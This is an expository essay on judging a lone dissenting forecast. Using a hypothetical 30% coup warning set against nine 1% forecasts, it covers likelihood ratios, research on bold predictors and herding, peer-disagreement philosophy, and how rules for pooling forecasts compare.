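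P(dissenter says 30%, given a coup) ÷ P(dissenter says 30%, given no coup)

The analyst doesn't have to believe that 30% is a sensible forecast. A forecast of 3% is strong evidence if it comes from someone who usually says 0.1% and says 3% only when a coup is close, but a forecast of 30% is no evidence if the person says 30% every year. Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, apply similar reasoning to a person whose stated probabilities contradict one another, treating those probabilities as imperfect measurements.

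*Combining Expert Judgments* (Morris, 1977) derives a rule for one well-calibrated expert who is estimating a continuous quantity, such as the price of oil. The decision maker multiplies their own probabilities by the expert's and rescales the result to sum to one. Applying that rule directly to a coup would be a mistake, because the dissenter's warning could lower the forecast. If the dissenter says 30% and the analyst says 1%, multiplying their odds of 3/7 and 1/99 gives a probability of 0.4%. The multiplication treats the dissenter as having started from 50%, so 30% counts as evidence against a coup. Dividing by the dissenter's real starting odds corrects this.

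The main objection to this approach is that nobody can supply its inputs. To use it properly, the analyst must know how often this dissenter would say 30% before a coup and how often in a quiet year, but most dissenters have not lived through enough coups for anyone to tell. Clemen and Winkler (1999), in *Combining probability distributions from experts in risk analysis*, point out that experts are valuable because hard data on many important risks are scarce. That scarcity also makes the experts difficult to check.

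The objection is right about precise ratios. But an analyst who refuses to estimate one still has to give a forecast, and every forecast implies some ratio. Staying at 1% implies a ratio of 1, and adopting the dissenter's 30% implies a ratio of about 42. Either ratio may be harder to defend than a rough estimate.

### Using a range

The analyst can show the uncertainty by choosing a low and a high value for each rate. Suppose the dissenter's past record suggests a hit rate between 30% and 60% and a false-alarm rate between 2% and 15%. The lowest likelihood ratio is 30 ÷ 15, or 2, and the highest is 60 ÷ 2, or 30. A forecast of 1% would then rise to between 2% and 23%.

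Whether that range is too wide depends on the decision. If the analyst's employer would review its evacuation plan at any risk above 1.5%, it should do so, since even the low ratio puts the risk above that. If it would close its office only above 25%, it should keep the office open, since even the high ratio leaves the risk below that. But if it would bring its staff home at, say, 10%, the range is too wide to settle the decision.

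In that case the analyst can work out the ratio that would change the decision:

ratio needed = odds at the threshold ÷ starting odds

Raising the probability from 1% to a threshold of 10% requires a likelihood ratio of 1/9 ÷ 1/99, or 11. With a hit rate of 45%, the middle of the range, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 4% or lower, which is one false alarm in 25 quiet years. Judging whether the rate is that low is much easier than estimating an exact ratio. An analyst who has followed the dissenter for ten quiet years and remembers two false alarms has good reason to think that the warning is too weak to raise the probability to 10%.

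If the analyst needs a single forecast, the right method is to average the hit rates and false-alarm rates separately, then divide the first average by the second. Giving equal weight to the two ends of each range produces a hit rate of 45%, a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, a ratio of 5.3 and a forecast of 5.1%. Averaging the extreme ratios of 2 and 30 gives 16, and a forecast of 14%. That is too high, because a warning is more likely to be false if it comes from someone who gives many false alarms.

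## Judging the dissenter's past record

To estimate the dissenter's hit rate and false-alarm rate, the analyst has to go through their past forecasts. The best known is often a success, such as the last coup or crash, which the dissenter predicted when almost nobody else did, and people have listened to them ever since. Research on such successes suggests that one famous hit is a poor reason to listen.

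### Why bad forecasters call extreme events

Business-school professors Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that correctly forecasting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. Extreme outcomes are rare, so a forecaster who uses all the available information seldom predicts one. People who overreact to signals predict extreme outcomes more often, as Fang explains in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, so they will also be right about them more often.

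A simplified version of the model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose two forecasters see the same noisy signal about next year's inflation, and the noise varies as much as inflation itself. The best forecast is then only half as far from average as the signal. The careful forecaster makes that adjustment, while the overreactor uses the signal itself as the forecast. In 10,000 forecasts, about 228 outcomes will be extreme, meaning more than two standard deviations above average.

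| | Careful forecaster | Overreactor |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme calls | 23 | 786 |
| Correct extreme calls | 14 | 145 |
| Share of extreme calls that are correct | 61% | 18% |
| Hit rate | 6% | 64% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.09% | 6.6% |
| Likelihood ratio of an extreme call | 67 | 10 |

The overreactor makes ten times as many correct extreme calls as the careful forecaster, but has twice the average squared error over all 10,000 forecasts. If the two types are equally common and the analyst knows only that a forecaster made a correct extreme call, there is a 91% chance that the forecaster is an overreactor. Yet an extreme call from the careful forecaster is much stronger evidence.

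Denrell and Fang tested the idea in two laboratory experiments. In an interview, *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013), Denrell says that others remembered some participants for wild bets that succeeded, but that these participants were on average the worst predictors.

The field data came from the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of about 50 economists. According to FT Alphaville's *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011), Denrell and Fang used predictions from July 2002 to July 2005 and defined an extreme outcome as one at least 20% above or below the average prediction. The analyst with the most correct extreme calls, six, "had, by far, the worst forecasting record", with an average error of 41.5%, compared with 17.4% for the others. Denrell also describes Sung Won Sohn, who correctly predicted high inflation after visiting a California jeans maker that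 couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous periods.

Across the economists, the correlation between success at extreme calls and average error was 0.53. A critic on the investment blog Daily Speculations fairly objects that three years of data is too little. The critic also objects that the measure of success almost guarantees the result, since anyone who often strays far from the average prediction will tend to have both more extreme hits and larger errors in ordinary periods. Denrell and Fang propose the same mechanism, so this hardly refutes them, but it does mean that the correlation can't show why some economists stray so far.

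Forecasters may make extreme forecasts on purpose. Mitchell and Pearce (2004), in *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, used the same newspaper's panel to investigate whether incentives lead professionals to make more extreme forecasts than they would if only accuracy mattered. Denrell thinks the panel's economists had no such incentive. But in a theoretical model by Lichtendahl and Winkler, which LeCompte summarises, forecasters who compete with one another have good reason to state extreme probabilities. Whether a dissenter is overreacting or self-promoting matters to the analyst, because an overreactor believes the 30%, while a self-promoter may admit in private to believing 10%.

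### Judging forecasters only after disasters

Because investigators look for warnings only after a surprise, they can also mistake a bad forecaster for a good one. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows how, using a simulation of 10,000 outcomes and three forecasters. The first used all the information available in advance, and the second always predicted the long-run average. The third, called the extremist, took the first forecaster's predictions and added 2.5 standard deviations to each.

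| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Best informed | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Long-run average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but scores best if we look only at the extreme outcomes. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that if nobody checks forecasts until a disaster happens, forecasters have an incentive to raise alarms, because a false alarm does them no harm and a correct one brings great personal benefit.

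As a remedy, Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping cases by what the forecaster said instead of by what happened. In the running example, the analyst would find every time the dissenter said about 30% and count how often the event followed. Using a hit rate alone would repeat the mistake of grouping by outcome, because it leaves out the years without an event.

### From interest rates to coups

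The survey results don't transfer directly to coups. An economist who predicts 6% inflation is wrong if it turns out to be 3%, but a dissenter who gives a coup a 30% chance isn't proved wrong if none happens. Large surprises were also common enough in the survey for one analyst to correctly predict six in three years. A coup forecaster's reputation is more likely to rest on one or two correct predictions, and Denrell thinks even two successful bold predictions are more likely to reflect luck than skill.

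The mechanism probably does transfer. In a remark to *The New Yorker* reproduced by NYU Stern's faculty news, Fang said that bold predictors tend to overestimate how likely extreme events are. That would make a dissenter's 30% too high whatever the subject. In the numerical example, the overreactor's advantage in correct calls also grows as the event gets rarer, from tenfold for an outcome with a 2.3% chance to more than a hundredfold for one with a 0.13% chance.

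But the example gives both forecasters the same signal. That is reasonable for economists, who mostly work from the same published statistics, but not for people forecasting coups. Someone with a friend in the presidential guard may have a much clearer signal than the other nine forecasters, and so can make a correct extreme forecast without overreacting. Before applying Denrell and Fang's result to a dissenter, the analyst should find out whether the earlier correct forecast came from better information or from a bolder reading of the same news.

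### Hedgehogs and foxes

Tetlock found a similar pattern among some 280 political experts in the study he published as *Expert Political Judgment*. Style of thinking separated the better forecasters from the worse ones. Using labels borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he distinguished *hedgehogs*, who apply one big idea to everything, from *foxes*, who draw on many ideas and doubt all of them. Gardner and Tetlock report that the hedgehogs did worse than random guessing, while the foxes did better than guessing and sometimes beat simple extrapolation. Collins's review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, adds that foxes were better calibrated and better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

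Hedgehogs' successes tend to be predictions of breaks from the trend. In his 2007 lecture *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, Tetlock credited them with occasionally getting the most far-fetched predictions right, such as civil war in Yugoslavia, Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and the collapse of the internet bubble. They also predicted a global depression, nuclear attacks by developing countries and a Dow Jones index of 36,000, none of which had happened by 2007.

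An analyst can often recognise a hedgehog from the way they write. Hedgehogs said "moreover" more often than "however", and were far more likely than foxes to call things certain or impossible. This is weaker evidence than a count of their forecasts, since the two groups overlapped. A hedgehog with a poor record can still offer useful arguments. Nouriel Roubini, the economist whom newspapers called Dr Doom, warned the IMF in 2006 that a collapse in housing would spread through the financial system. According to FT Alphaville, his reasoning would have been useful even if he had been wrong about how bad the recession would be.

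### Does forecasting skill last?

The Good Judgment Project provides good evidence that forecasting success isn't mostly luck, so a dissenter's past record can be informative. Kokotajlo reports a correlation of 0.65 between forecasters' accuracy in one year and the next. People who did well on one region, type of question or time frame also tended to do well on others.

Atanasov and colleagues studied 515 of the project's forecasters on 481 questions. They split each person's questions into two random halves, and accuracy on one half had a correlation of 0.75 with accuracy on the other. The average person answered 113 questions, so each half contained about 57. If luck averages out over independent questions, these figures imply a simple rule for how far to trust a score:

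weight on the person's own score = n ÷ (n + 19)

where n is the number of questions and the rest of the weight goes to the average forecaster's score. After 57 questions the person's own score gets 75% of the weight, and after ten it gets only 34%. This rule suits ordinary questions. On questions where nearly everyone says 1% and nearly nothing happens, each answer reveals much less about skill, so the analyst would need many more of them.

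Forecasters who make small, frequent changes to their forecasts also tend to be more accurate. They had an average Brier score of 0.29 on the project's 0-to-2 scale, against 0.43 for those who made large, infrequent changes. Superforecasters gave about five forecasts per question and moved by 11 percentage points at a time, while the main group gave two and moved by 20. The size of a person's changes on one half of the questions correlated at 0.45 with their errors on the other half. The size of changes is a weaker guide than past accuracy, but it is useful when most of a dissenter's forecasts haven't been settled yet.

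Small changes are a sign of skill because skilled people's first forecasts were better and needed less changing. Making changes smaller doesn't itself improve forecasts. When the researchers shrank every change by up to 30% and recalculated the forecasts, scores got up to 4% worse.

It isn't clear how far this applies to sudden events. On questions where nothing changed before the deadline, forecasters who moved in small steps were clearly more accurate. On the remaining questions, the link was only a third as strong, and too weak to rule out chance. Atanasov and colleagues also warn that their findings may not hold where large shifts are common. So an analyst shouldn't mark a dissenter down for jumping from 1% to 30% after definite news of a plot, though a habit of large swings back and forth on all sorts of questions is a bad sign.

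### Ten warnings and one coup

Suppose the dissenter has given ten warnings at 30%, about different countries, and one coup followed. Well-calibrated warnings would have been followed by three on average, but ten cases are too few to establish that the dissenter's "30%" really means 10%. If the coups are independent, the chance of exactly one in ten is 39% when the true rate is 10% and 12% when it is 30%, so the result is only 3.2 times as likely under the lower rate.

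| Coups after ten warnings | How many times likelier if the true rate is 10% than if it is 30% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12 |
| 1 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.22 |

An analyst who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should now give the lower one a 76% probability and treat the dissenter's next 30% forecast as about 15%. With one more coup, the evidence would have slightly favored the higher rate. Thirty warnings with three coups would favor the lower rate by 33 to 1, but at one warning a year that record would take three decades to collect.

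The dissenter's warnings may still be valuable even if only one in ten comes true. If the base rate for these countries was 1%, such a warning has a likelihood ratio of 11. The dissenter is overconfident, but the nine forecasters who stayed at 1% underestimate the risk by a factor of ten.

Whether the ratio is 11 depends on how often the dissenter gave no warning. Suppose one dissenter gave the ten warnings over 200 country-years. That period had two coups, and the dissenter warned of one. The hit rate is 50%, the false-alarm rate is 9/198, or 4.5%, and the ratio is 11. Another dissenter has an equally good list of ten warnings and also warned of one of two coups, but over only 20 country-years. The false-alarm rate is now 9/18, or 50%, so the ratio is 1 and the warnings are worthless.

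### Putting a record together

The analyst should start by collecting all of the dissenter's forecasts, including those on dull questions, not only the ones other people quote. A selective sample can mislead people even when they know it is selective. In the experiment reported in *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* (2021), people who saw successful companies founded by college dropouts were 55 percentage points more likely to bet on another dropout's company than people who saw graduates' companies. Participants made these bets even though they acknowledged that the examples were biased.

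The analyst should next count the quiet periods. If the dissenter wrote about a country every year and raised no alarm, those years count as calm. The analyst should leave out years when the dissenter wrote nothing, because there is no way to tell whether they were calm or busy.

A dissenter's record deserves more weight when it covers questions similar to the one being forecast. According to Kokotajlo, past performance in the same broad field best predicted future accuracy in the Good Judgment Project, but nearly all of the evidence concerns political events no more than a few years away. A good record on elections and treaties is therefore a better reason to trust a dissenter about coups than about technology. It may not help at all in judging their forecasts of distant dangers, since the Forecasting Research Institute found that people's short-run accuracy did not predict their views on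 long-term risk.

Finally, the analyst should pull the dissenter's rates towards those of an average forecaster by adding imaginary years, the same method that gave a steadier base rate. Take the dissenter with a 50% hit rate and a 4.5% false-alarm rate, and suppose the average forecaster who gives such warnings has rates of 20% and 5%. The hit rate is based on only two coups, so the analyst might add four imaginary coups at the average rate, which gives (1 + 0.8)/(2 + 4), or 30%. Adding 50 imaginary quiet years gives a false-alarm rate of (9 + 2.5)/(198 + 50), or 4.6%. The likelihood ratio falls from 11 to about 6.5, and a warning now raises the forecast from 1% to 6% instead of 10%.

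Using four imaginary coups is a judgement call. Adding two would give a ratio of about 7.5, and adding ten would give about 5.4. These ratios are all well below the 42 that the analyst would need to adopt the dissenter's 30%.

### A dissenter who rarely dissents

Denrell and Fang's result is about people who make many extreme calls. Someone who agrees with the consensus on nearly everything, is accurate when they agree, and breaks away only occasionally looks much more like the careful forecaster in the example, whose extreme calls were right 61% of the time. What successful bold predictions signal about competence depends on how many unsuccessful ones the person also made, so Denrell goes too far in saying that they don't signal competence at all.

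Suppose the dissenter in the running case has answered 300 questions alongside the other nine and disagreed sharply with them on six, saying 30% each time. Two of the six events happened. That result is 3.3 times as likely if the true rate is 30% as if it is 10%, which is modest evidence for taking the dissents at face value. The other 294 answers strengthen that evidence, because someone who habitually overreacts would have dissented far more often.

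A forecaster who rarely dissents overall may still have a fixed idea about one subject. If all six dissents were about coups, and the dissenter answered only eight questions about coups, they dissented on three-quarters of them. The analyst should therefore count dissents separately for the subject of the warning. Individual economic forecasters often overreact to news, so even a careful dissenter's estimate may be somewhat too high. But Bordalo and Gennaioli find that the consensus forecast underreacts to the news those forecasters receive, so the estimate from the nine may be too low.

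## Finding out why the dissenter is alone

A dissenter's past record gives the likelihood ratio of the warning taken by itself. But nine other forecasters answered the same question and didn't warn, which may be evidence against a coup. The strength of that evidence depends on why they didn't warn.

### Fifty experts and one warning

Suppose fifty experts follow a country where the base rate of coups is 1% a year. Each warns before 20% of coups and in 2% of quiet years. One of them is now warning of a coup.

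If the analyst picked this expert in advance and hasn't heard from the other 49, the likelihood ratio is 20 ÷ 2, or 10. The forecast rises from 1% to 9.2%.

An analyst who knows only that somebody has warned has much weaker evidence. If the experts judge independently, all fifty stay silent in 0.98^50, or 36%, of quiet years, and somebody warns in the other 64%. Somebody almost always warns before a coup, so the ratio is about 1 ÷ 0.64, or 1.6, and the forecast rises only to 1.6%.

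Now suppose the analyst has heard from all fifty, who saw the same evidence and judged it independently, and exactly one warned. An expert is slightly less likely to stay silent before a coup (80%) than in a quiet year (98%), so each silence multiplies the ratio by 0.80/0.98, or 0.82. One silence hardly matters, but 49 of them do:

10 × (0.80/0.98)^49 ≈ 0.0005

On average, ten of the fifty experts warn before a coup and one warns in a quiet year, so a single warning is what we should expect if no coup is coming. The forecast falls to about 1 in 200,000. That figure is too small to believe, since it assumes 49 perfectly independent experts, but the warning has clearly become evidence against a coup.

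The result changes again if only the dissenter could have seen the evidence, perhaps through a friend in the presidential guard. The other 49 would then have said the same thing whether or not a coup was coming, so their answers are not evidence either way and the ratio returns to 10. The same fifty answers can justify a ratio of 10 or 0.0005, depending on why the dissenter is alone.

The range is narrower with only nine silent forecasters, but the reason the dissenter is alone still matters. In the table, all ten forecasters in the running case are assumed to have the experts' hit and false-alarm rates.

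| Why the nine didn't warn | Likelihood ratio | Forecast, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| They saw the evidence and judged it independently | 1.6 | 1.6% |
| One judged the evidence and the other eight copied | 8.2 | 7.6% |
| They could not see the evidence | 10 | 9.2% |

An analyst who thinks the first and last rows are equally likely should forecast about 5.4%. The analyst can often improve on this by asking a few questions.

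### Causes and tests

The philosopher Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, separates trust in a person's information from trust in their judgement. Suppose a good weather forecaster gives a 5% chance of rain but doesn't know that you have seeded the clouds. You should adopt the forecast they would give if they knew about the seeding, rather than the 5%. A drunk forecaster, by contrast, has plenty of information but poor judgement.

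The analyst can test for a *private fact* by telling the nine what the dissenter knows and asking them to forecast again. If they move from 1% to 20%, they had disagreed with the dissenter because they didn't know the fact. If they stay at 1%, they have considered it and given it little weight. When the dissenter must protect a source, the analyst can ask the nine a hypothetical question instead: "What would you forecast if an officer had told you this?" Either way, their new forecasts already include the fact, so the analyst shouldn't also multiply their odds by the dissenter's likelihood ratio.

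Sometimes the dissenter knows the same facts as the other nine but has a *different model* of how coups happen. The dissenter may think unpaid soldiers are enough to bring down a government, while the nine think soldiers rarely act without a general. If the analyst gives the dissenter's model a 20% chance of being right, the forecast is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 1%, or 6.8%.

The analyst can test the models by asking both sides to forecast something that will be settled sooner. Suppose the dissenter gives a 60% chance of a barracks mutiny within two months, and the nine give 15%. A mutiny would raise the chance that the dissenter's model is right from 20% to 50%, and two months without one would lower it to about 11%.

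A *different reading of the question* is easier to detect. The analyst can ask all ten to say, in their own words, what would count as a coup and by when. If the dissenter also counted failed attempts, and half of all attempts succeed, their 30% is equivalent to 15% on the question the analyst asked. It can also help to ask them to predict one another's answers, since a dissenter who is surprised by the others' 1% may have been answering a different question.

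*Incentives* can affect what the dissenter or the majority says. A pundit may gain attention by warning of the event, while an employee of an AI laboratory may have a lot to lose by doing so. The analyst can compare what people say in public with what they say privately or anonymously, and ask what each forecaster would lose if their forecast were too high or too low.

Even a contest for accuracy can push the consensus too low. In the Good Judgment Project, superforecasters' average forecasts fell below the base rate in roughly the last ten days before questions closed. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, suspect that some were trying too hard to come first. Someone who believes 5% but reports 0.5% gets a better Brier score (0.000025 instead of 0.0025) whenever the event doesn't happen, which is most of the time, although honest reporting still scores better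 on average. If the nine are competing for a prize, the analyst should ask whether they really believe their 1%.

The last possibility is plain error. The dissenter may have typed 30 instead of 3, or given a ten-year probability for a one-year question. The analyst can check by asking the question again a few days later, in a different form and without showing the first answer. Someone who said 30% and now says "one in 30" has probably made a slip.

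### Bias, information and noise

Satopää and colleagues have also estimated how much of forecasters' error comes from bad judgement and how much from missing facts. They divide the causes of error into three and illustrate them with a game. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, and forecasters give the probability of two heads. Without further information, the right answer is 25%.

A forecaster who learns the result of the first toss will say 50% after heads and 0% after tails. This variation comes from *information*. A forecaster who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 36% before any toss and will be too high on average, which is *bias*. A third forecaster mistakes the result of an unrelated toss for that of the first, and also says 50% or 0%. This variation is *noise* because it is unrelated to the outcome.

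An analyst who hears only "50%" can't tell whether it came from the first forecaster or the third. Satopää and colleagues think it is difficult, and arguably impossible, to separate noise from bias using forecasts of a single event. Their statistical model compares many forecasts with many outcomes instead.

They applied it to Good Judgment Project questions open for at most 180 days, using forecasts from 30 days before the outcome. For most groups of ordinary forecasters, eliminating noise would have cut the Brier score by about 50%, eliminating bias by roughly 25%, and full information would have removed the rest. Superforecasters had more information than ordinary forecasters, but lower noise accounted for more of their advantage.

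These results make noise a reasonable first guess when an ordinary forecaster gives an odd answer, but it is a less convincing explanation in the running example. If random error were often large enough to move a forecaster from 1% to 30%, the other nine would probably not all have said 1%, unless they had copied one another. A one-off large mistake, or a real reason for the disagreement, is more likely. The estimates may also not apply to events this rare, because about 19% of the questions ended in a change from the status quo.

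How the analyst should combine the ten forecasts depends on whether the dissenter has made a random error or knows something the others don't. In a later paper, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. Averaging is therefore a sensible way to handle a dissenter's random error, but it gives too little weight to a fact that only the dissenter knows.

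### When nine forecasts count as one

Nine agreeing forecasts are much stronger evidence if the forecasters worked separately. If they are equally good and any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of ρ, a group of n is worth this many independent forecasters:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.1, nine forecasters are worth five independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, they are worth only 1.2.

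One possible cause is *herding*, which means moving towards other people's forecasts instead of relying on one's own evidence. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (Da and Huang, 2019) studied herding on Estimize, a website where professionals and amateurs forecast company earnings. The site recorded whether users looked at existing forecasts before making their own. Those who looked gave less weight to their private information. Their forecasts became more accurate, but the group's average became less accurate because it left out useful private information and early mistakes persisted.

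People who choose to look at others' forecasts might be those with little private information, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They hid the existing forecasts from randomly chosen users, collected a blind forecast from each, then showed them the other forecasts and let them revise. Across 13 stocks, the average of the blind forecasts was more accurate for ten, less accurate for two and the same for one. In November 2015, Estimize began hiding the consensus from all its forecasters, and its average forecasts improved over the following year.

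Experts are open to influence too. Dräger, Gründler and Potrafke (2025), in *Peer Effects in Macroeconomic Expectations*, surveyed economists in 135 countries in 2022 and told some of them the inflation rate that other experts in their region expected. Each additional percentage point in that figure raised the economists' own forecasts by 0.17 points, and about 40% of the effect remained three months later. Economists who saw the figure also made smaller errors, so a forecaster can have good reason to follow others even though doing so makes the group less informative.

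Professional forecasters don't always follow the consensus when nobody shows it to them. Rülke, Silgoner and Wörz (2016), in *Herding behavior of business cycle forecasters*, found that forecasters generally seemed to move deliberately away from one another, though some evidence suggested they did so less when uncertainty was high. Allayioti and Garratt, in *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, examined forecasts for nine currencies up to 2024. One test suggested herding in 86% of cases, but the share fell to 44% when they used the previous consensus instead of the current one. Tests based on forecast errors pointed more often to the opposite of herding.

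It is hard to tell from the forecasts alone why a dissenter stands apart. Clements (2015), in *Do US Macroeconomic Forecasters Exaggerate their Differences?*, notes that forecasts cluster when people share information, even if nobody pays attention to the consensus. *Assessing the Evidence of Macro-Forecaster Herding* (2014) traces conflicting test results for inflation and growth forecasts mainly to individual quirks and reporting errors.

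Shared sources are as much of a problem for the analyst as imitation. The philosopher Kelly (2011) writes in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence". He borrows an example from G. A. Cohen, who noticed that nearly all philosophers of his generation trained at Oxford accepted a certain distinction about truth, while most trained at Harvard rejected it. Students who believe something because their teacher does may well be right, but their agreement adds no evidence beyond the teacher's opinion.

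The nine may also have taken their 1% from the same table of past coups. If the analyst started from that table too, their agreement is no new evidence for the starting probability or against the dissenter. The analyst should ask each of the nine what they read, when they last looked at the country, and whether they saw the other forecasts before giving their own. Their agreement would deserve far more weight if each had separately studied this year's reports from the barracks.

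### Sincere dissent and devil's advocates

If nobody in a group disagrees, its leader may appoint a *devil's advocate* to argue against the majority. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether this works as well as sincere disagreement. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of the experiments, in which each participant discussed a compensation case with what appeared to be other people. Two of them agreed with the participant that the payment should be low. In some groups, another person argued for a high payment, either sincerely or because the experimenter had assigned that role.

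Both versions used the same preprogrammed arguments, so only the apparent sincerity differed. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. The devil's advocate mostly led them to find more support for their original view rather than think about it in new ways.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, measured the number and quality of the solutions people produced. They used three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to believe the assigned position, one known to reject it, and one whose real opinion was unknown. Sincere dissent worked better than all three. Nemeth's explanation is that you can't really argue with someone who is only pretending (*Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Behavioral Scientist).

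Nemeth also says that a dissenter can free others to think for themselves even when the dissenter is wrong. This is a good reason to let the dissenter speak to the nine, but only after all ten have written down their forecasts, because discussion makes later forecasts less independent. It isn't a reason to believe the 30% forecast, because the experiments measured thoughts and solutions, not the accuracy of forecasts.

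The analyst also needs to know whether the dissenter chose to dissent or was assigned to. Someone assigned to argue that a coup is coming will do so every year, so their warning is not evidence in itself, though any new facts they find still count.

### Disagreement between equals

Suppose the tests reveal no private fact, misunderstanding or slip. The ten forecasters have the same evidence and similar records, but they still disagree. Philosophers call such people *epistemic peers* and have long argued about how far peers should move their views towards one another's.

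Elga and David Christensen both favour giving weight to each side. On Elga's *equal weight view*, if you thought beforehand that you and a friend were equally likely to be right in a disagreement, you should still think so once you disagree. Suppose instead that you both judge a long series of horse races and you are 70% confident of being right whenever you differ. You would eventually conclude that you are the better judge without ever learning who won a race, which Elga calls absurd.

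An example of Christensen's appears to count against this view. Two friends split a modest restaurant bill, and one calculates a share of $28 while the other gets $280. The first friend doesn't seem to need to treat both answers as equally likely. Elga replies that the friends should ask what they would have expected beforehand if one of them gave an answer the other found insane. Most people would expect the insane answer to be wrong. The nine could perhaps dismiss a forecast of 99.9% this way, but 30% isn't an absurd figure for a country with recent coups.

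Kelly objects that the equal weight view throws away the original evidence. The opinions of two people who disagree are facts about the world, like the colour of a piece of litmus paper, and Kelly sees no reason to count those facts while ignoring all others. On Kelly's *total evidence view*, a reasonable belief depends on both the original evidence and what other people concluded from it.

Kelly imagines a mathematician who finds a valid proof, which colleagues then examine independently and mistakenly reject. After the first rejection, the mathematician should be a little less certain, but the proof is still very strong evidence. As more colleagues reject it, their combined opinions count for more, and with enough of them the proof hardly matters.

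Elga and Kelly differ on how far a dissenter should move toward nine equals who disagree. On Elga's view, if the nine judged independently, the dissenter's own assessment should count for a tenth of the total. A plain average of the ten forecasts is 3.9%, though Elga's rule doesn't always amount to averaging. Kelly also thinks the dissenter should become less confident, but how much depends on the evidence. A dissenter with a copy of the plotters' orders could stay near 30%, while one with only a vague sense that the army is restless should end up close to the nine. Both philosophers would give the nine less weight if the nine had copied one another.

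Neither view has won general acceptance. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out that some peers of the equal weight view's supporters reject it, so by its own rule the supporters should become less confident in it. Justin (2025), in *More hope for conciliationism*, defends the idea that peers should move towards one another, which critics had declared dead.

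Elga admits that people in political arguments rarely count their opponents as peers, because they also think those opponents are wrong about many related questions. Judging forecasters is easier because the analyst can use their scores on questions with known outcomes, without first taking a side on the coup.

If the analyst can't examine the dissenter's evidence, it's best to ask, as Elga does, how often one forecaster like this has been right when disagreeing with nine like these. If the evidence is available, Kelly's advice is better, because a forecast based only on a count of opinions would be the same whether the dissenter had the plotters' orders or only a hunch. But the analyst can misread the evidence too, so an analyst who finds the dissenter's memo convincing should show it to somebody who hasn't seen any of the ten forecasts and ask them for a probability.

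## Combining one outlier with a group of forecasts

After learning all they can about why only one forecaster disagrees, the analyst still has to combine the ten forecasts into one. The result ranges from 1% to 30%, depending on which of the usual pooling rules they use.

The *median* is the middle forecast when all ten stand in order of size. A *trimmed mean* leaves out the highest and lowest forecasts and averages the rest. The *arithmetic mean* adds up the ten probabilities and divides by ten. The *geometric mean of odds* multiplies the ten odds together and takes the tenth root, which is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds:

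pooled odds = [(1/99)^9 × 3/7]^(1/10) = 0.0147, a probability of 1.4%

The analyst can also multiply likelihood ratios instead of averaging forecasts. Each forecaster's ratio is their odds divided by the odds everyone started from, and the combined odds are the starting odds multiplied by all ten ratios. If everyone started from a base rate of 1% and the nine have learned nothing since, their ratios are all 1. The dissenter's ratio is 42, so the combined forecast is 30%.

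| Rule | Forecast | Likelihood ratio this implies for the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1% | 1 |
| Trimmed mean | 1% | 1 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.4% | 1.5 |
| Arithmetic mean | 3.9% | 4 |
| Multiplying the evidence | 30% | 42 |

Choosing a rule therefore means making a judgement about the dissenter, even if the analyst doesn't notice it. An analyst who takes the median treats the warning as worthless. The dissenter whose past record gives a ratio of about 6.5 should move the forecast to 6%, but none of these rules produces that figure.

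The rules also differ in how they respond when the dissenter becomes more certain.

| Dissenter's forecast | Median | Geometric mean of odds | Arithmetic mean | Multiplying the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 3% |
| 30% | 1% | 1.4% | 3.9% | 30% |
| 90% | 1% | 2.0% | 9.9% | 90% |
| 99% | 1% | 2.5% | 10.8% | 99% |

Both means also depend on the size of the group. If 99 people say 1% and one says 30%, the arithmetic mean falls to 1.3% and the geometric mean to just over 1%. The extra 90 people may only have read the same table of past coups as the others, in which case they reduce the dissenter's influence without adding evidence.

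### Multiplying the evidence

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out the conditions under which each rule gives exactly the right probability. Multiplying the odds is right if the forecasters are calibrated, started from the same probability and have independent evidence, as long as the shared starting probability counts only once. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) gives an example in which two experts start from 80%, or odds of 4, and independent evidence takes each of them to odds of 8. The correct combined odds are 8 × 8 / 4 = 16, or 94.1%. Without the division by 4, the starting odds would count twice and the result would be 64, or 98.5%.

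This mistake is very large for rare events. In the running case, multiplying the ten forecasters' odds gives a chance of about one in two quintillion, because it counts the rarity of coups ten times.

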